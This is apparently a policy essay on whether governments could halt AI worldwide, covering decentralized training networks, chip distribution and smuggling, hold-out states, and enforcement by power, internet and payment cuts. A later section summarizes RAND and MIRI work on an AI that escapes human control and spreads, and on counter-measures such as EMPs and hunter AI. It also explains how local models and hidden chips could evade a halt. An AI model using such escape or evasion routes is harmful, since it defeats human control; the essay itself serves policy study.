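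A dispute in April 2026 suggests that a blockchain network can still have people in charge. Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted its run, and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied suspending payments to Covenant's projects. But The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* notes that he did not respond to the claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves upgrades. If Covenant is right, a government could slow or change much of Bittensor by ordering three people to act.

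Training has continued there without Covenant. The same part of the network produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model with 10 billion weights. *Teutonic is live*, on the enthusiast site TAO Daily, quotes a plan for a model with a trillion.

A network without a gatekeeper is also easy to sabotage. When Cruz's team opened an early version of its system to everyone in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. A government could join such a network like anyone else, see which computers were taking part, and feed it bad results. Operators can defend against this by checking members and their work, but a government can then order whoever does the checking to stop.

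The argument about specialized hardware is much weaker for small models. A 27-billion-weight model fits on one gaming card and needs no network. Peer-to-peer inference would add the most for models slightly too large for one home computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, would fit on three 32 GB gaming cards in three different homes. If each handover between homes took a twentieth of a second, the model could produce up to about six tokens per second. Three friends could do that without a marketplace, and nobody outside the group would receive an order or have much reason to notice.

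### Customer-identity rules

Some governments want cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2021 President Trump told the Commerce Department to write such rules for foreign customers of US clouds, and the department published a draft in January 2024. Providers would have to collect and verify names, addresses, means of payment and other details, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The draft was not yet final in mid-2025, when Kryś and colleagues complained that work on identity checks and on monitoring what customers run was too slow.

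The draft's checks were meant for foreign customers, but a provider has to check every customer to find out who is foreign. Anthropic had the same problem with the Fable 5 order.

Checks cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. Suppose compliance takes one employee at $150,000 a year. For CoreWeave, with revenue of $1.9 billion in 2024, that is less than 0.01% of revenue. A provider that rents out 200 H100s at $2 an hour each, 70% of the time, takes in about $2.5 million a year and would spend 6% of it. A gamer who rents out one card could not do the checks at all, so the marketplace would have to. The draft offered exemptions to providers with an approved program against abuse, but running such a program costs money too. Some small providers would probably close or sell to larger ones, which would make the market more concentrated and easier to supervise.

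A government could exempt small customers and still find large training runs, but the exemption would work badly for inference, which takes far fewer GPUs, as *The Closing Window* points out. A customer could rent the 20 H100s that Kimi K3 needs for about $40 an hour, at $2 each. A threshold low enough to cover that customer would also cover many universities and startups, and one low enough to cover someone running a 27-billion-weight model would cover everybody who rents a single gaming card.

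Identifying a customer also doesn't reveal what they are running. If a job is spread over several clouds, each provider sees only its own part, and Kryś and colleagues think such jobs will be hard to detect unless providers share information. If all AI had to be halted, providers could avoid some of this difficulty by switching off every GPU. But that would also stop weather models, film rendering and other work unrelated to AI, so providers would soon have to judge requests for exceptions.

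Marketplaces have to pay the machine owners, so they often have records that websites like Hugging Face lack, showing who the owners are and what hardware they have. A government could use those records to contact thousands of owners after closing a marketplace. It would miss people who had never listed a machine, and it would have no direct power over owners abroad.

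## Countries that might not join a halt

A government can shut down data centers on its own territory, but it has little power over machines in a state that refuses to cooperate. How much AI keeps running during a halt therefore depends on which countries stay out and how many chips they have.

### Where the chips are

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, all former supercomputing leaders, had only marginal shares. The dataset covers only systems that researchers could identify, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is public about China's data centers.

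Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs and chip production records. By October 2026, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The earlier estimate put China's share at 15%, but the difference is weak evidence of a decline because the two methods count different things.

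Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining 18% would be about 3 million. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's capacity, according to MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026).

Some published figures for the Gulf states' AI computing power are far too high. Voronoi (2025) lists more than 23 million H100-equivalents for the United Arab Emirates and more than 7 million for Saudi Arabia. The numbers seem to come from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), which added up 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset. The UAE figure alone exceeds the world total. Voronoi also lists only about 188,000 chips for the country, so each chip would have to equal more than 120 H100s. The totals probably include planned sites.

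American export approvals are a better guide. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. These figures don't include other purchases.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of AI chips in Russia, which has faced Western chip sanctions since 2022. One of its best-known AI machines, which the internet company Yandex built in 2021, has 1,592 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

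| Place | Estimated capacity | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72%, or about 12 million H100-equivalents | Chips that arrived since 2022 |
| China | About 10%, or 1.7 million | The same, including Chinese-made chips |
| European Union | Under 5%, or less than 0.9 million | A 2025–26 estimate |
| UAE | About 80,000 | One approved purchase |
| Saudi Arabia | About 80,000 | One approved purchase |
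| India | About 38,000 GPUs of various types | A government program, late 2025 |
| Russia | About 500 | One Yandex supercomputer |

Chips can be rented in more places than these shares suggest. Gomes cites a count of cloud regions, the areas in which a cloud company groups its data centers, in which 30 countries had regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 of these GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

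### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press reports described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of gray-market dealers in China by the likely sales of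 each, which gives about 700,000.

The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. In one reported case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes other routes, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia.

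Trade records suggest that large numbers of chips are smuggled into China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure is the total power of data centers filled with H100s, it equals about 1.1 million chips. This is well above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and it covers a period most of a year longer.

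China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. These would match 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory. If it could use only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

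Legal imports could add a similar amount. US officials approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so that stockpile alone could increase China's capacity by about a third.

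### Where a chip is and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That is almost the same as the share located in the United States, but the two figures cover different machines. US hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, Epoch AI notes, while most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. Users may be in other countries still, since many of these systems are available remotely, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

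A government can inspect machines in its own country, cut their power or seize their chips. The owner's home government can order the company to switch the machines off and punish it for refusing. In June, a US government order made AWS stop offering Fable 5 in all its regions, including those abroad.

If a company's home government and the government hosting its data center disagree, the data center's location probably matters more than the company's nationality. An American company could switch off its data center in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE could take over the building and restart the chips with a downloaded model. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control.

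China could order one of its developers to stop using rented chips in Malaysia, but the chips' owner could then rent them to somebody else. A US rule issued in November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting American computing in overseas data centers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The United States could close those data centers in a halt without China's help.

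Chips smuggled into China are harder for the US government to find than for the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, and Chinese customs have recorded many of the servers that contain them, so the Chinese government could probably find a large share if it wanted to. *The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that foreign inspectors would use.

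### How many copies China could run

Suppose every country except China joined a halt. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 1.2 million came from legal imports and domestic production and 660,000 from smuggling.

Kimi K3's weights fit on 20 H100s, so 1.9 million H100s could hold 95,000 copies, with little memory left for conversations. Moonshot reportedly recommends 64 chips per copy for commercial service, which would reduce the number to about 30,000. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for chip smuggling, that number would be between 23,000 and 44,000.

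One copy can serve many users. After loading the weights, 64 H100s would have about 3.5 terabytes of memory left, enough for 1,000 conversations at 3.5 gigabytes each. At that rate, 30,000 copies could handle 30 million conversations or AI agents at once. China would also want chips for training and other work, but a tenth of its capacity would still support 3 million conversations or agents.

This calculation treats every H100-equivalent as an actual H100, but the unit measures computing power, not memory. Most of Huawei's 2026 chips have 128 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for an H100. All the chips Huawei makes that year could together hold the weights of about 110,000 copies of Kimi K3, compared with only 44,000 if they are counted as 880,000 H100s.

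Smaller countries that stayed out of a halt could still run many copies of an AI model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the UAE was approved to buy in 2025. At 64 chips per copy, either could run around 1,250 copies. Yandex's supercomputer could run about 25, though more slowly. Russia, India and the Gulf states would struggle to replace their chips without imports, whereas Huawei's output in 2026 equals nearly half of China's stock at the end of 2025.

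### Why a state might refuse

Armed forces use AI to analyze intelligence and plan operations, and few governments would give that up during a war or a serious standoff. *The Closing Window* warns that states may be unwilling to let others track the chips in their sensitive military data centers. It adds that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips, so serious talks about a halt could set off a buying rush.

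A government may also doubt that its rivals will comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. The treaty had no inspections that might have exposed the program.

Rhodium Group describes a similar concern in the United States, where Anthropic and others argue that the country can risk slowing down only if China does too. They want tighter chip controls, which would slow China without its consent. Beijing may suspect that a proposed halt is also meant to slow China.

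China could gain from a halt that everyone obeyed. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the United States has 7 times as much computing in 2027 as Chinese firms can use if its export controls are lenient, and 12 times as much if it enforces them strictly. A halt would take away that advantage. The United States may have the most to lose, since China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's estimate.

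Countries will probably become more likely to refuse a halt as their economies come to depend on AI. A hospital or bank that has reorganized its work around AI can't quickly return to its old methods, and a government would have to justify the disruption to voters. The Gulf states have another reason to object, since they are investing in data centers partly to earn money from something other than oil.

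Staying out also becomes more tempting as more countries join. China now has about a seventh of American computing capacity, but if everyone else stopped, it would have nearly all the working AI in the world. It could use that advantage in research and espionage, or sell access to foreigners whose own services had closed. Even 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of today's total, would then be valuable. But a lone hold-out would be an obvious target, and *The Closing Window* suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of hold-outs.

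### Secret military sites

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images to track construction at Horinger, where cooling towers, backup generators and parked cars are visible. It estimates that the computers there draw 170 megawatts.

A thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling, and fit in one large room. They could run 15 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each. A military base could use that much extra electricity without attracting attention abroad, and inspectors might have to enter the base to find the chips.

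A state might refuse to let inspectors in because it was hiding AI chips, or because the site held code-breaking equipment or a new missile, and outsiders could not tell which. *The Closing Window* points out that a state that has honestly accounted for all its chips still has to convince its rivals that it has no others.

Arms control treaties have tried to expose hidden sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, though the host may conceal unrelated secrets. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. Spying has sometimes worked better. Western agencies discovered Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran admitted its existence in 2009. But that plant required a large excavation and specialized equipment, while a room of AI chips can look like any other server room from outside.

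States could turn off or disconnect their chips at declared sites and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. *The Closing Window* treats this as a last resort because it would also stop harmless uses of AI. A complete halt would stop those uses anyway, so the check would do little further harm. But it would not reveal undeclared sites, and better tracking of new chips would come too late for the chips already at those sites.

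### What governments agreed in 2026

None of the agreements that governments announced in 2026 requires anyone to stop running AI. After a US-China summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account the countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military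 SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Even if this agreement were binding, both armies could keep using AI as long as a person took part in the decisions.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, the two countries together have about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity.

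Britain is seeking a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The compact does not yet bind any country, and Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

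Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, as do India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, but the UAE does not. The group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so one reluctant member could weaken the text and others could later ignore it. A promise to keep AI under human control might lead countries to build better ways of switching it off, but each government would still decide whether to use them.

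## Electricity, internet access and payments as means of enforcement

A government that joins a halt still has to stop AI on its own territory, including on machines whose owners it cannot identify. All of those machines need electricity, most use the internet, and anyone who rents computing has to pay for it. Governments already regulate utilities, internet providers and banks, and could order them to cut AI off. But a utility or a bank knows very little about what a customer's computer is doing.

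### Disconnecting large data centers

The AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that servers, networking and cooling would bring the total to about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. Actual use is lower because the chips don't all run at full power at once.

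Much of this power goes to sites that are easy to find. The largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A site this big has its own high-voltage connection, so the grid operator can disconnect it without cutting off its neighbors. Epoch AI has more trouble finding sites under 100 megawatts, and a site just below that size could still hold roughly 70,000 H100s.

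The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires utilities to be able to cut power to most new customers on high-voltage lines when the grid runs short. In July 2026 the state's regulator applied the law to a planned 260-megawatt AI data center next to a wind farm. The data center will have to disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). The developers objected that such fast shutdowns damage hardware and lose data. The regulator replied that they had accepted this risk in return for a quicker connection.

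These powers exist to prevent blackouts, so Texas would need a new legal basis to use them in a halt. Under the same law, the grid operator can tell large customers with enough backup generation either to reduce their demand or to run on their own generators, so the computers could keep running.

An accident in Virginia showed how quickly data centers can switch to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that a fault on one transmission line at 7:56 am on July 22, 2026, caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to switch. Most data centers' backup generators burn diesel, and operators commonly store enough for a day or two. A government that wanted the machines off would have to stop fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out, or send someone to the building.

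The accident also suggests that a halt should be gradual. Demand on the regional grid, which PJM operates, fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. Two earlier events in the same area had involved about 1,500 megawatts each. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. PJM describes large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. If a government disconnected every AI site at once, the drop in demand would be several times larger than in the accident and might cause blackouts elsewhere. Grid operators could avoid this by disconnecting the sites in turn over some hours.

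Cutting power only to data centers that run AI would do little harm to the power system, because AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, less than lighting does (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). It would, however, disrupt anything else running in the same buildings. A new site full of GPUs may run almost nothing but AI, but an older cloud data center may also hold hospital records and airline bookings.

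### Data centers with their own power plants

Data center developers in a hurry increasingly build gas plants on site, since a grid connection can take years. By October 2026, the research firm Cleanview had counted 4.9 gigawatts of such plants operating at American data centers and 15.8 gigawatts under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Developers had announced more than 115 gigawatts in total. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported just 2 gigawatts operating worldwide in March. Cleanview and BNEF may count differently, so the growth between March and October is uncertain.

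Many of the announced plants may never run. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that a large number are still at an early stage, partly because demand at AI sites changes too fast for gas plants to follow easily. Those that are built can be very large. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts for its computers and more than five hundred gas engines.

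Generating its own power protects a campus like that from blackouts, but much less from its own government. Although the grid operator can't shut it down, the gas supplier could stop its engines by closing a pipeline valve, because they burn far more fuel than anyone could store on site or bring in by truck. The campus is also impossible to hide, and a court can fine the company that owns it.

### China's Bitcoin miners

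China has already used power cuts to halt one kind of computing, Bitcoin mining, in which large numbers of specialized computers compete to solve puzzles and earn cryptocurrency. In June 2021, as part of a national crackdown, the province of Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining sites within two days.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, then rose to 22% by September. They suspected that miners had kept mining in secret and disguised their location until they felt safe. The computing power devoted to Bitcoin worldwide roughly halved, then recovered by the end of the year because many owners had shipped their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States.

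AI chips could make the same journey if some countries stayed out of a halt. Hiding them would probably be a little harder than hiding mining machines, because a miner can spread machines over many small sites with little loss, whereas the largest AI models need their chips close together. But those models don't need very many chips. With cooling, the 20 H100s that hold Kimi K3 draw about 28 kilowatts, as much as four home chargers for electric cars.

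### Gaming computers and other small machines

A gaming computer with an RTX 5090 draws perhaps 800 watts when it runs a model, about as much as a household heater on a low setting. Running it nonstop would use 19 kilowatt-hours a day. An average American household uses 29, according to Ostrovsky, so the bill would rise noticeably. The electricity company would see the increase but couldn't tell whether it came from a computer, a heater, a hot tub or an electric car.

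Police have looked for suspicious electricity use and heat, mostly to find cannabis farms. In 2021, officers in the English West Midlands raided a suspected cannabis farm and instead found about a hundred computers mining Bitcoin with stolen electricity. The same machines would not be conspicuous if they were spread across a hundred homes.

Where homes have smart meters, the utility can often disconnect a single household remotely, but this would also cut power to the refrigerator, the lights and perhaps medical equipment. Limiting each home's consumption would be milder, but a limit low enough to stop the computer would also prevent the use of many heaters and ovens. Laptops running small models use even less power, and a solar panel with a battery can run one indefinitely.

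### National internet shutdowns

Governments have cut whole countries off the internet many times through internet providers, usually during protests, wars or elections. Each provider announces to other networks which addresses they can reach through it. If it withdraws the announcements, outside traffic can no longer reach its customers. Egyptian providers withdrew about 3,500 of these announcements within minutes on the night of January 27, 2011. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed connected for several more days.

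| Place and date | How long | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Five days | At least $90 million | OECD |
| Kashmir, 2019–20 | More than five months, then slow mobile data for a year | $2.4 billion in the first four months, including the effects of a curfew | Local chamber of commerce |
| Iran, November 2019 | About a week | About $600 million | Top10VPN, a privacy software review site |
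| Kazakhstan, January 2022 | About five days | About $410 million | Top10VPN |

These estimates are rough, and it is hard to separate the effects of a shutdown from those of the unrest around it. They are also a poor guide to richer countries. In a 2016 study for Facebook, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a highly connected economy loses at least 1.9% of its daily output when the internet goes down. For the United States, which produces about $30 trillion a year, that would be $1.6 billion a day. The true figure is probably higher now that more shops, hospitals and factories depend on online services.

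Political pressure may end a shutdown before the costs do. The Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet at the end of September 2025, which disrupted banks, flights and aid work, and restored it after about two days. A halt would have to last for months or years. A government can keep a region offline for that long, as happened in Kashmir, but Kashmir was under military control and its people had little say.

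### Which AI stops when the connection fails

Cutting internet access immediately stops a hosted AI service for anyone who can no longer reach its servers, but users may still be able to reach servers in their own country. During Iran's 2019 shutdown, a domestic network kept many local banks and websites working while most foreign ones were unreachable. A provider on such a network could continue to offer a downloaded model to the whole country.

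Local copies of a model keep running when internet access is cut off. The owner of a gaming computer would lose web search and software updates, and an AI agent could no longer send email or rent more machines. The model could still write code, analyze documents already on the computer or work through a chemistry problem. A company with its own servers could serve its whole staff over the office network. An internet shutdown would therefore greatly hinder an AI-run cyberattack, which has to reach its targets, but would do almost nothing to stop someone from getting dangerous instructions from a local copy.

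A partial internet shutdown would affect the copying of models far more than their use. A 56-kilobit-per-second telephone modem could deliver a 500-token answer, about two kilobytes, in a third of a second, but would need about seven years to transfer Kimi K3. Someone with even a very slow link to a foreign AI service, perhaps by satellite phone, could keep using it, while people sharing large weights would depend on portable drives.

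Governments can also order providers to block only the addresses of AI services, which costs the economy much less than a full shutdown. Users can get around such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer somewhere else.

### Cutting off payments

Anyone who rents computing power has to keep paying for it, usually by card or bank transfer. Visa and Mastercard handle most international card payments, so a government that persuades both to drop a business can cut it off from customers who pay by card in much of the world.

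WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Amazon removed the site from its servers on December 1, and the company that translated its web address for browsers dropped it a day later. PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America then stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered any of these companies to cut off WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks said the following year that it had lost 95% of its revenue.

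The diplomatic cables stayed online. WikiLeaks was back under a Swiss address within hours, and supporters had set up more than a thousand copies of the site within about ten days. The payment blockade nearly bankrupted the organization but did not remove a single document, and donors later sent bitcoins. A developer of open-weight models could similarly go out of business while copies of its models remained in use.

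Recent sanctions show how the method works on rented computers. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. Around the same time, Dutch police supported the sanctions by taking 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam, which they could do because they had physical access to them. Aeza, a similar company, moved part of its network to a newly registered British firm after the US sanctioned it that July, and the US had to sanction that firm too.

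Payment controls can also affect respectable companies. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other online services within days, although India had imposed no sanctions of its own. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cut-off.

A large country can prepare for being cut off from foreign payment networks. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, which made it harder for Russians to rent foreign servers. The cards still worked inside Russia because the country had built its own payment system after earlier sanctions. Many Russians also got cards from banks in neighboring countries.

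Banks would find large AI customers more easily than small ones. Renting the 20 H100 GPUs to run Kimi K3 would cost about $350,000 a year, and a bank could well ask about a sum that large. But the payment record shows only the cloud company, not the model, and most of that company's customers use its services for other purposes. GPU marketplaces that take cryptocurrency would be harder to cut off, though the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash lost most of its users once ordinary companies stopped dealing with it.

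Banks cannot stop someone from running a model on hardware they already own. The gaming computer needs no rental contract or subscription, and its electricity, about $3.30 a day at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, is part of the household bill. A government could still block payments for new graphics cards, but that would only limit how many machines people add.

### Vermeer's three emergency options

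*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the US research organization RAND, considers how the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to an AI system that has escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity. The paper examines three options with global reach. It leaves out cutting the power to particular data centers because the effects would be too local.

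Vermeer describes three ways to attempt a global internet shutdown. The first extends Egypt's method to the world's largest networks, which would have to withdraw their routes almost simultaneously. Most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the withdrawals.

The second option is to shut down the root of the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run the 13 root servers are American, so Vermeer thinks this might be more feasible. Because other computers keep copies of the records, most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names.

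The third method is to disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic and the points where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than a thousand such exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest. At best, all three methods would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from each machine and coordinate the work without the internet.

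A nuclear warhead detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

He gives four conditions for this to make sense, and doubts that anyone could meet them all:

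- The pulse would have to damage the computers. A metal-sided building without windows weakens it tenfold, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it.
- The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose much of their power supply and communications.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a first strike.

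Vermeer describes two types of **counter-AI tools**. Digital vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. A hunter/killer AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centers while its opponent had to find hardware wherever it could, but it might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative.

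In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted Chinese spyware from about 4,258 American computers. The spyware contained a delete command, and its victims presumably wanted it gone. Deleting copies of Qwen would be harder, because they have no such command and their owners want to keep them. Remote deletion also cannot reach a computer that its owner has disconnected from the internet.

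Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be effective, which makes preventing a crisis more important, and that governments should plan together before one occurs. He assumes harder conditions than a halt would face. Cooperating governments could give orders to their own providers, and most people, unlike a very capable AI, could not manage without domain names. But collateral damage is a stronger objection to a halt, because a government that might accept losing the internet to save humanity would hardly accept it to stop people using a year-old chatbot.

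### What advocates of a halt propose

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) reaches a similar view of AI that has spread to private machines, and includes a four-part list of emergency measures. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

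Authorities would first trace a rogue AI to the hardware it runs on, for example through its internet address. They would limit its spread with identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work websites, where an AI might earn money or hire people. They would also fix software vulnerabilities in advance and urge the public not to help the AI. Stock exchanges, power grids and supply chains would get circuit breakers to stop a failure in one part from spreading to the rest.

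For emergencies in which other measures fail, Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI that runs only in data centers. For AI on personal computers, they suggest research into electromagnetic weapons, pervasive cyberweapons and shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but say it is unclear whether any of these could work. Most identity checks would have little effect on a person who runs a model at home, since that person can pass them.

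| Lever | Who operates it | What it stops | What keeps running | What else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting large sites | Grid operators and utilities | Data centers without their own power | Sites on backup or on-site generation, and small machines | Other services in the same buildings |
| Cutting gas or diesel supplies | Pipeline and fuel companies | Data centers that generate their own power | Small machines | Little, if the supply serves only the data center |
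| Cutting power to homes or districts | Utilities | Nearly all computers there | Machines with batteries, solar panels or generators | Heating, refrigeration and medical equipment |
| National internet shutdown | Internet providers | Access to foreign hosted services | Local copies, and sometimes domestic services | Banking, trade, hospitals and public services |
| Payment blockade | Card networks and banks | Rented computing, once credit runs out | Owned hardware, and rentals paid in other ways | Lawful customers of the same companies |
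| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear-armed states | Unprotected electronics under the blast, perhaps | Shielded computers and those elsewhere | Power and communications, with a risk of nuclear war |
| Counter-AI tools | Governments, if anyone builds them | Copies on connected machines, perhaps | Disconnected machines | Other people's computers, if the tools get out of control |

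## How much AI a shutdown of the largest data centers would stop

Closing the hyperscalers' data centers would idle about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. It would stop a different share of AI use, but nobody has measured that share well. The best AI still available would be at least as good as the best open-weight model. Closing more data centers would hardly change that, because running a copy of that model takes so few chips.

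### The chips that would remain

Companies had bought chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in boxes or half-built server halls. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Shutting down the hyperscalers' 71% would leave about 4.6 million of the 16 million running. The plausible range is 3.5 million to 5.8 million, where the upper figure assumes that every chip sold was already running.

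Hyperscalers don't publish lists of their chips, so Epoch AI estimated the 71% from chipmakers' revenue and analysts' reports. Nvidia has said that its five largest customers account for slightly more than half of its data-center revenue. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which raises the hyperscalers' share of the total.

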